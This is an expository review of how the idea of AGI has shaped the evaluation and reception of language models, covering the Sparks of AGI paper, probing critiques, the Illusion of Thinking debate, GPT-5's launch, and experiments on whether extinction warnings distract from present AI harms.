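Searches found no experiment that compared people's judgements of an existing AI system with and without the label "AGI" or "superintelligence". A small or unpublished study may exist, but the best-known experiments use other words.

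The closest surveys are about future systems. GovAI's respondents supported developing "high-level machine intelligence" less than developing AI, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, but they were reacting to a more powerful technology rather than a new name for the same one. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* also covers public attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence, not how people rate a chatbot that someone has called AGI.

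*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports experiments in which people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth experiment left out the explicit labels for autonomy and sentience, because the words alone might trigger ideas that people already had. An experiment on AGI should likewise test whether the name has an effect beyond that of the description. Some participants could read that an assistant is "early AGI", and others that it "can do many kinds of mental work".

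A full experiment could work like this:

1. The researchers choose a real AI assistant and 40 office tasks, some easy for it and some hard. They run it several times on each task to measure how often it succeeds.
2. Every participant reads the same factual description of the assistant. At random, they also read that it is "early AGI", that it is "not yet AGI", that it is "a step towards superintelligence", or nothing more.
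3. Participants predict how often the assistant will succeed at each task, and earn more money for more accurate predictions.
4. They use the assistant on some of the tasks and decide which of its answers to accept. Then they make predictions for the remaining tasks.
5. Finally, they explain what they think "AGI" means.

The fourth step would show whether a label affects people's behavior as well as their beliefs, and whether its effect disappears or reverses with use. The question about the meaning of AGI has to come last, because asking it earlier would make the group with no label think about AGI too.

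Half of each group could also see the assistant's past test results. Langer and colleagues expect names to matter less when people have such information. Pataranutaporn made a related proposal in Scientific American for an AI "nutrition label" listing a model's training data, known biases and possible misuses. If seeing test results removed the effect of the word "AGI", publishing them would be simpler than arguing over the word.

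The experiment would need to be large. Each group needs about 16*s*²/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, where *s* is the standard deviation of people's predictions. If predictions of the success rate have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, detecting a 5-point effect requires 400 people per group, or 1,600 for the four descriptions. With about 40 people per name, as in Langer and colleagues' first study, researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 16 points or more.

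They would also have to be careful about whom they exclude. The fourth experiment on autonomy and sentience dropped 114 people from the "neither" group for failing an attention check, but only 9 to 22 from each of the other groups. Removing many more people from one group can undo the random assignment, because those who remain may be unusually attentive. Keeping everyone in the main analysis would avoid this problem.

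If Schwarz and Bless's model is right, describing the assistant as "early AGI" will raise people's estimates of it, and describing it as "not yet AGI" will lower them. If both descriptions raised the estimates, any mention of AGI would make the assistant look better, even when the description denies that it is AGI.

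## 2022 to 2025: the same models read as early AGI and as lacking intelligence

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who knew how language models worked still disagreed about how intelligent they were. In March 2023 a team at Microsoft called GPT-4 an early version of AGI. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published tests of newer models under the title "The Illusion of Thinking". We can't isolate the effect of a label from this disagreement, as we could in an experiment that assigned labels at random. But the researchers tested real systems, so we can ask whether the idea of AGI changed what they measured, how they interpreted the results, or only the headline.

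### A unicorn drawn in code

Microsoft's paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The researchers tested the model on problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology. They had six months with it before its release, while working to build it into the Bing search engine, according to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023).

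The paper's first author, Sébastien Bubeck, said on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) that the team looked beyond standard benchmarks because GPT-4's training data might have included the answers. Google had hidden a code in its benchmark BIG-bench to reveal whether a model had been exposed to it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Tests designed for people also take some abilities for granted. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a website that offered mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, but such an interview doesn't check whether candidates will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not. Bubeck said that a headline about Amazon hiring GPT-4 would therefore mislead, though a few minutes later he called the model "absolutely superhuman at coding".

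Bubeck preferred creative questions whose answers he didn't expect to find online. He asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents, which meant specifying each shape and its position in code. The drawing was crude, but it had a head, legs, a tail and a horn, and Bubeck was confident that nobody had ever posted a unicorn in TikZ. To check further, the team deleted the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did. Bubeck concluded that it "really understands what is a unicorn".

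Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* describes another test, in which the researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, spreading the eggs over it in rows, and resting the laptop on the eggs. The bottle would go on the laptop, and the nail on the bottle cap, point up.

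ELIZA could not have done either task, and a program that only copied stored text would have struggled too. The drawing is good evidence that GPT-4 could combine facts about unicorns with a drawing language. Saying that it understands unicorns is a broader claim, because someone who understands what a unicorn is can also imagine one upside down. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes a stricter test in which models had to write code to draw objects rotated or flipped, without using a ready-made rotation command. To check that they had followed the instruction, they also had to draw a line at the top of the canvas, which should have moved with the object. Across the paper's 11 kinds of task, models did consistently worse on unusual versions like these but did not fail completely.

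A bad drawing is also hard to interpret. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) points out that the model may have failed to work out a sensible layout, or may have worked one out and failed to express it in code. A single picture doesn't show which failure occurred.

### What outsiders could not check

Other researchers could not repeat Microsoft's tests on the same system because OpenAI changed GPT-4 before releasing it. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) found that GPT-4's TikZ sketches included more of the requested objects, in the right places, than those of GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. This supports the claim that GPT-4 was a clear improvement, but doesn't confirm any particular result Microsoft reported from the early version.

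The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders couldn't know whether a puzzle was new to the model. His colleague Ernie Davis told him that OpenAI had also begun adding users' experiments to the training data, so a new puzzle might not stay new for long. Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and asked whether a calculator or ELIZA might also count as an early, incomplete AGI.

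The comparison with a calculator doesn't account for the breadth of GPT-4's abilities, which was the paper's main point. But Marcus was right that "early yet incomplete" rules out very little. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that a performance result is only as general as the set of tasks, which the person making the claim usually chooses. Here Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, both set the standard and decided that GPT-4 had begun to meet it, though that doesn't make the result false.

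The phrase "sparks of AGI" seems to have been chosen after the tests. Fox Business, citing the New York Times, reports that Bubeck and Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, were unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour and chose the phrase because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. The idea of AGI influenced the measurements as well as the title. The team had been looking for general intelligence from early on, so they tested many fields, invented new puzzles, and reported gaps that a coding benchmark would have missed.

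### Which claims held up

Bubeck thought GPT-4 lacked two things it needed to be AGI in the full sense. It couldn't remember earlier conversations, and users couldn't easily teach it anything lasting. The zeros for memory on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale later confirmed both criticisms.

Bubeck also reported that GPT-4 could not plan ahead. In his favourite demonstration, he gave it a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asked which single digit to change to get a different total, such as 595. A person could try the digits in turn and find that changing the 3 to a 4 works. GPT-4 picked a digit almost at random and then produced a justification for its wrong answer. Bubeck suspected that training a model to predict the next word might be enough to produce intelligence, but that the model would need some other way of working when it answered. The "reasoning models" that companies released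 from late 2024, which write out and revise intermediate steps before they answer, largely supported this view.

Bubeck's clearest test for future models was whether they could prove theorems that people could not. GPT-4 failed it, but he thought a later model might plausibly pass. He imagined a model proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. He wondered whether such a proof would be what people had wanted if no human could understand the concepts in it.

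The reasoning models that followed show that GPT-4, like Goddard's rocket, belonged to a line of systems that could be developed much further. They don't show that GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn was good evidence of this in 2023, or settle whether "early AGI" was the right description of a model that kept no memory between conversations.

### World maps and the inflation of birds

Some researchers looked for intelligence inside the models instead. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to language models, including Meta's Llama 2, and recorded the models' internal activity as lists of numbers. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that converted those numbers into latitude and longitude. The predicted positions formed a rough map of the world, which many people on X took as evidence that the models did more than parrot their training text.

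Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, tried to show that such patterns are easy to find. They took the coordinates of places in the world's ten top-ranked football countries, added random noise to them, and fed them into a small, untrained neural network along with many irrelevant random numbers. A probe fitted to the network's activity for some of the places still put the others in roughly the right parts of the map.

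The probe also succeeded on an untrained network, so a successful probe is not enough to show that a model has learned anything. But Altmeyer and colleagues had put blurred coordinates into that network's input, whereas Llama 2 received only names. The word "Paris" doesn't contain the city's latitude, so Llama 2 must have got most of that information from training. A closer comparison would probe an untrained copy of Llama 2 that was given place names. If the probe found no map there, training must have produced the map in the trained model.

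In their second example, they applied principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many related numbers with a few, to the interest rates on American government bonds. The first two summary numbers closely followed the average rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Economists find both quantities useful, but nobody thinks the method understands economics.

The third experiment used FOMC-RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that other researchers had trained to classify statements from the US central bank. Altmeyer and colleagues fitted probes that predicted inflation from the model's activity about as well as a simple forecast based on past values. They then gave the model made-up sentences about birds, such as one about keeping the number of doves on target to avoid "dovelation". If the model understood prices, they argued, the probes should treat these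 sentences like random noise. Instead, the probes predicted high inflation when bird numbers were rising and low inflation when they were falling, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices.

The probe was evidently reacting largely to wording, which may be a fault of the probe rather than the model. Altmeyer and colleagues had fitted it only to central bankers' statements, in which "inflation" almost always refers to prices, so fitting it did not require separating prices from birds. The weaker effect for birds suggests that the model's activity did differ between the two. A larger model can also be tested more directly, by asking it whether an increase in doves makes groceries more expensive.

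Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that meaningful patterns inside a model cannot count as evidence for AGI. This is true of patterns that appear just as often in simple models as in intelligent ones, and their experiments found some patterns of this kind. But they did not test GPT-4, and the Microsoft team had relied on GPT-4's output rather than on probes of its internals. Altmeyer and colleagues also recommend a better rule, which is to state in advance what a model without the ability would do and then try hard to show that the model being tested does no better. For the unicorn drawing, that would have meant deciding beforehand which drawings a program could assemble from familiar pieces of code.

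They also argue that excitement about AGI and the human tendency to see minds in things lead researchers to over-interpret such results. They cite psychological research on pattern-seeking and confirmation bias in support, but they did not test whether AI researchers interpret the same map differently when they have AGI in mind.

### Six traps

The computer scientist Talia Ringer told Wired that Microsoft's paper showed interesting phenomena and then made "some really over-the-top claims", according to Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). Two years later, in a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ringer and 15 co-authors argued that pursuing AGI worsens six problems, or "traps", in how the field sets its goals (*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*).

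Three of them are mainly about who chooses the goals and why. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a goal as purely technical when it involves political or ethical choices. A "goal lottery" happens when luck or incentives, such as the rewards for topping a popular benchmark, lead people to adopt a goal with little merit. "Normalized exclusion" means leaving affected communities and other academic fields out of the decision. The "illusion of consensus", "supercharging bad science" and "generality debt" relate more directly to how people judge existing systems.

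The illusion of consensus arises when people use the same term and wrongly assume that they agree on what it means. The paper shows that researchers define AGI differently, but they may know that they disagree. The reception of Microsoft's paper is better evidence of the illusion. Bubeck said that intelligence has nothing to do with being able to handle every environment, and that this confuses many people about AGI. Fox Business told its readers that AGI is "a machine that can do anything the human brain can do". A reader who combined that definition with Microsoft's conclusion would have got a more dramatic claim than Bubeck intended. A survey could measure how common such misunderstandings are by asking researchers what they mean by AGI and what they think their colleagues mean.

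The argument about bad science has three parts:

- If a goal is vague, researchers can't tell whether a test measures it. Critics have long asked, for example, whether "language understanding" benchmarks measure understanding.
- Papers often mix engineering with science. Building a system that scores well is an achievement, but it doesn't test an explanation of why the system works.
- Researchers present exploratory work, which looks for interesting patterns, as if it had confirmed a hypothesis they had stated beforehand.

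*Sparks* has the third problem. Trying many tasks is a sensible way to explore an unfamiliar model, but the paper's conclusion about AGI reads as if the team had set out to test for it.

Vague concepts are common in science, however, and researchers can make them more precise without giving them up. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, notes that nobody directly observes gravity or motivation either. Scientists can use such concepts if they share an understanding of them and show that their tests measure what they are supposed to. He especially emphasizes prediction. A program's score of 80% on a set of mazes is of little use if most of the mazes were easy, but an estimate of the largest maze it can reliably solve helps predict how it will do on new ones. By this standard, a measure of general ability would be useful if it predicted performance on tasks outside the test. The paper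 on the six traps doesn't compare research that mentions AGI with similar research that doesn't, so it can't show that the term makes the science worse.

Generality debt means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. Like financial debt, it leaves more to deal with later. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality", including doing many tasks, handling unfamiliar data and surprising people. Engineers can test a bridge-inspection program on bridges, but a program sold for everything has no normal operating conditions to test it under. Burden's account of why such testing is hard supports the concern. If tasks vary in three ways, with ten possibilities for each, there are 1,000 combinations to check, and if they vary in ten ways, there are 10 billion.

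This is the most convincing of the three arguments, but it applies to general-purpose products whether or not their makers talk about AGI. Customers would use ChatGPT for medical questions and homework even if nobody had coined the term. Broader training can also improve performance at a narrow task. Bubeck described an experiment in which one neural network trained only on systems of equations with three variables, while another trained on the same equations plus Wikipedia. Only the second could solve systems with four or five variables.

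The paper responds to the view that AGI is a good goal and only needs better definitions. It credits Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* with separating disagreements that other definitions conflate, and concedes that such efforts might avoid some of the traps. It still rejects AGI as the main goal because a single goal conflicts with having many specific ones, because the term's cultural associations encourage hype however carefully it is defined, and because technology should aim to benefit people.

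The first reason is an argument against making AGI the only goal, but not against pursuing it alongside others. The paper presents the field's decades of neglecting deep learning as regrettable, and a field that welcomes many approaches should have room for people trying to build general systems. Goertzel originally complained that the field had too little room for them. The third reason does not apply to someone who wants AGI because they expect it to benefit people. The second is the hardest to answer, because a definition in a paper has little influence on what readers imagine. It is also a claim about readers that experiments could test.

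### The Illusion of Thinking

Critics of *Sparks* had warned against reading too much into a model's successes, but a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), drew sweeping conclusions from models' failures. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves for *n* disks, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

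Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each level of difficulty and checked every move with a simulator. Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also wrote less before answering, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues wrote that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

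Lawsen (2025) made two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. One was that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible. A boat for three people can't get six or more pairs across, but Apple's researchers had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. They dropped the impossible puzzles in a revised version, explaining that the "dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, which understates the problem. The researchers replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

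Lawsen's other objection was that models ran out of space to write down their moves, or stopped early to save it. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to write out the solution for 12 disks. But the models had failed with well under 12, as Lawsen acknowledged after correcting an earlier calculation. Shojaee and colleagues added that with eight disks the first mistake typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. But he ran few trials, and writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized one.

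Later experiments mostly went against the explanation based on space. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and it still had trouble at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) let a model make each move separately and see the result, but this did not delay the collapse in its performance.

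In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one can return, repeatedly. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. It had little difficulty with a boat for two, the version in which the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. That failure was therefore specific to certain models, not a limit of reasoning models in general.

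A sudden collapse can also occur when a solver's skill doesn't change at all. If each move has the same chance of being right, the chance of a perfect solution falls very quickly as the number of moves grows:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% accuracy per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

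In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. They attribute many failures on long tasks to mistakes in carrying out a plan, and find that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, as Bubeck had noticed with GPT-4. *LEAD* (2026), which reuses two of Apple's puzzles, also stresses execution and finds that models need to break long tasks into parts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did this with 20 disks. It gave language models one move at a time, had them vote on each, and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. People designed that division of labour, so the result isn't evidence that a model could have organised the work alone.

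A constant error rate can't explain all the failures. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve an 11-move River Crossing puzzle about 90% of the time, but the models Apple tested mostly failed. Still, Shojaee and colleagues had good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable over long sequences, and much weaker evidence of a fundamental barrier. They compared the models with each other but not with people, many of whom would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, which we would not take as proof that they could not think.

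AGI played a smaller part here than in Microsoft's paper. Shojaee and colleagues mention that some researchers see reasoning models as steps towards more general AI, but the accuracy figures don't depend on that. The broad idea of "generalizable reasoning" affected the measurements in one respect, because it was their reason for not letting models use tools or write programs. It affected the interpretation more, because it led them to treat failures at particular puzzles as possible evidence about reasoning in general. The title, "The Illusion of Thinking", went further still. "Thinking" was the companies' name for the text that models write before answering, and it is a good example of McDermott's wishful mnemonics, but showing that the name is an overstatement doesn't show that the models do not reason.

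### GPT-5 and the missing leap

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD (Smith, 2025, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*). Armstrong wrote in *ChatGPT-5 launch took the shine off OpenAI* that many people, including some investors and company founders, had expected something that felt like AGI and got "a capable, more reliable" model instead. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quoted a researcher who said the model would be better than earlier ones but was "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting".

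Schwarz and Bless's model predicts this when people use AGI as the standard of comparison. Compared with GPT-4 instead, GPT-5 was a large improvement, scoring more than twice as high on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 had other causes. OpenAI had released the reasoning model o3 in April 2025, so anyone who compared GPT-5 with o3 rather than GPT-4 saw a much smaller improvement. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* mentions misleading graphs and usage limits at the launch. It also reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that tests how well systems handle unfamiliar problems, against 16% for xAI's Grok 4. Marcus, in *GPT-5 hot take*, used that comparison to argue that GPT-5 was "still part of the pack", while acknowledging "good progress on many fronts". People can reach this verdict by comparing GPT-5 with a rival product,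 without having expected AGI.

Other verdicts were harsher. Calcalist (2025) suggested that GPT-5 might not be a noticeable improvement on the previous generation, and treated OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o as an indirect admission of this. But many users had asked for GPT-4o because they liked its manner, which isn't a measure of ability. Futurism collected reviews that called the launch "messy" and said the model had "landed with a thud". These articles show how some of the press reacted, not what most users thought, and few of their writers had to specify which earlier model they were comparing GPT-5 with.

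Whether writers compared GPT-5 with AGI or with GPT-4 mattered most when they moved from judging the product to discussing the future of the technology. Calcalist asked whether generative AI was already nearing its limits, and The Conversation (2025) suggested that GPT-5 might mark the end of building ever more complicated models. A single release that fell short of AGI was poor evidence for either idea, especially when it had improved so much on GPT-4.

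## 2023 to 2026: news coverage and whether talk of extinction hides present harm

In the spring of 2023, warnings that future AI might wipe out humanity got wide news coverage. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn about the technology. On 30 May AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

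Critics replied that such warnings drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Political scientists have since named this claim the distraction hypothesis. It concerns which of AI's problems people worry about, rather than how capable they think a system is.

### The case that extinction talk distracts

In mid-May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that people should recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and concentrate on present problems. In June, the Nature editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" compared warnings of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

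Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American. The harms they listed included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They partly blamed overstated research, such as Microsoft's "Sparks" paper, for drawing attention away from these harms. In their account, a company exaggerates what a current model can do, people who fear extinction cite the exaggeration, and regulators then spend their time on imaginary scenarios.

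Hanna and Bender also called language models enormous Magic 8 Balls with no ability to reason. GPT-4's unicorn drawing is evidence against that description, but the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm doesn't depend on the description being true. A regulator could neglect wrongful arrests even if GPT-4 were as capable as Microsoft thought.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that the risk of extinction makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight. The five ethicists point out that many of the people giving the warnings run AI companies and so have a conflict of interest. They also worry that charitable money will be diverted. The philosopher William MacAskill, who argues for giving priority to the long-term future, concedes that this means moving some resources away from present concerns such as global poverty.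 The ethicists think the focus on extinction also distracts from AI's benefits and from other possible catastrophes, such as drug-resistant microbes. They still want a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside these subjects.

The critics needed to explain how concern about one risk would reduce concern about another. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, suggested that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell us which topics get less attention as a result. Someone who reads an article about extinction might otherwise have read about biased hiring software, or about something unrelated to AI, such as football.

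The complaint that such talk distracts from present AI is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews conducted in 2020 with 25 scholars, who thought that stories about superintelligence and miracle solutions distracted the public from what AI could really do. The complaint continued after 2023. In May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the BBC that companies' warnings about their own products were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and diverted attention from environmental damage and exploited workers. None of these critics measured whether concern about present harm had fallen.

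### Price's reply to Nature

The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, accused Nature's editors of forgetting the basic safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

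Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard for AI, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. Even a one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. One objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, and the median estimate of 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey supports this.

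This is a good argument against dismissing the risk, but it doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis. Nature's editors could have been wrong about extinction and right that talking about it crowds out other subjects. Price addresses the claim about crowding out more briefly. He asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since good regulation has to deal with both and decisions made now will limit later choices. In their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan similarly argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

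These are reasons why people should care about both, but whether they do is an empirical question. Schwarz and Bless's model of assimilation and contrast allows for either result. Someone who reads that AI could destroy humanity might come to see AI in general as dangerous, including the program that screens job applications. Or they might decide that the program hardly matters compared with human extinction.

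### AGI and extinction in the news

Leading American newspapers hardly mentioned AGI in the year before ChatGPT. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. The few articles that used the terms "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" tended to criticise them as unrealistic. Few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, but a quarter raised bias or inequality, a fifth raised surveillance or privacy, and more than half described technical shortcomings. These newspapers were printing the kind of stories about everyday, narrow AI that the scholars interviewed in 2020 had wanted to see more of.

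When the newspapers discussed the future, they mostly expected AI to get better, and these articles were more favourable than those that discussed only the present. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, compared with 12% of those that quoted no such person. If anything hid present harm that year, it was much more likely to be developers' enthusiasm than fear of extinction.

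News coverage can also rely on the idea of AGI without using the term. According to Nieman Lab, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues found in 2018 that nearly 60% of British articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. They thought the coverage led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could together solve almost any problem. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that news coverage of AI was largely positive and focused on economics.

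Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) examined 5,846 English-language articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. After the release, coverage rose tenfold, gave more space to experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger.

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 by theme:

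| Theme | Headlines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% |
| Explanation of AI or a product | 173 | 26% |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% |
| Negative capabilities, including mistakes and misuse | 77 | 11% |
| Experiments, humour and unclassified | 84 | 13% |

Warnings of danger outnumbered headlines about negative capabilities by more than three to one, which seems to support the critics, but the "impending danger" theme was broad. It included a Daily Mail headline that AI would put a quarter of jobs at risk and an Independent headline about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". Roe and Perkins did not count these separately, so their 37% figure covers the whole theme, not just headlines about extinction. They also stopped collecting headlines on 30 May, the day of the extinction statement, so they missed the coverage that followed it.

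Percentages are a poor guide to whether one subject crowds out another when total coverage is growing. Roe and Perkins found 38 headlines in January and 195 in May. If present harm had accounted for half of the headlines in January and a quarter in May, its share would have halved, but the number of headlines about it would have risen from 19 to about 49. A reader who saw every headline would have learned more about present harm in May, though one who saw only the front page might have learned less.

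Broader samples suggest that extinction remained a minor theme. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts the risks mentioned in news from 27 countries into six groups. Effects on society came first and legal problems second. Existential risks came fifth overall and fourth in Europe. Environmental risk, one of the present harms that Bender thinks the companies' warnings conceal, came last. The ranking can't show whether journalists would have written more about energy and water if they had written less about extinction.

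*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that attention to most types of risk varied by country, so Roe and Perkins's British headlines may not be typical. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, one each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, all of which compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Such a comparison can bring the idea of catastrophe into an article mainly about something else, and counting articles by their main topic would miss it.

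### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. They ran three experiments, with different participants each time:

- **Study 1**, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans.
- **Study 2**, in May 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
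- **Study 3**, in June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

Each participant saw either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. The headlines were about catastrophic risks, immediate harm such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In Studies 2 and 3, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi added those two questions because the "capability" ratings in Study 1 might have mixed likelihood with impact.

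The headlines about catastrophe had these effects, compared with seeing no headlines:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
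| Capability to cause present harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause present harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If the headlines had no effect, an average of about three of the 69 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

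The headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, which shows that participants had absorbed them. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harm. Six of the seven estimates for present harm were positive, though only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 was clearly distinguishable from zero after the adjustment. Participants in every group also rated present harm as more likely than catastrophe and AI as more capable of causing present harm, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

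The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed the threshold after adjustment. As a share of its scale, it was about as large as the rise of 0.18 in Study 1. A contrast effect would produce such a fall, because job losses or misinformation might well look less important next to extinction. Assimilation would produce a rise like the one in Study 1. Both effects could occur at once if people thought AI more able to do everyday harm but considered that harm less serious.

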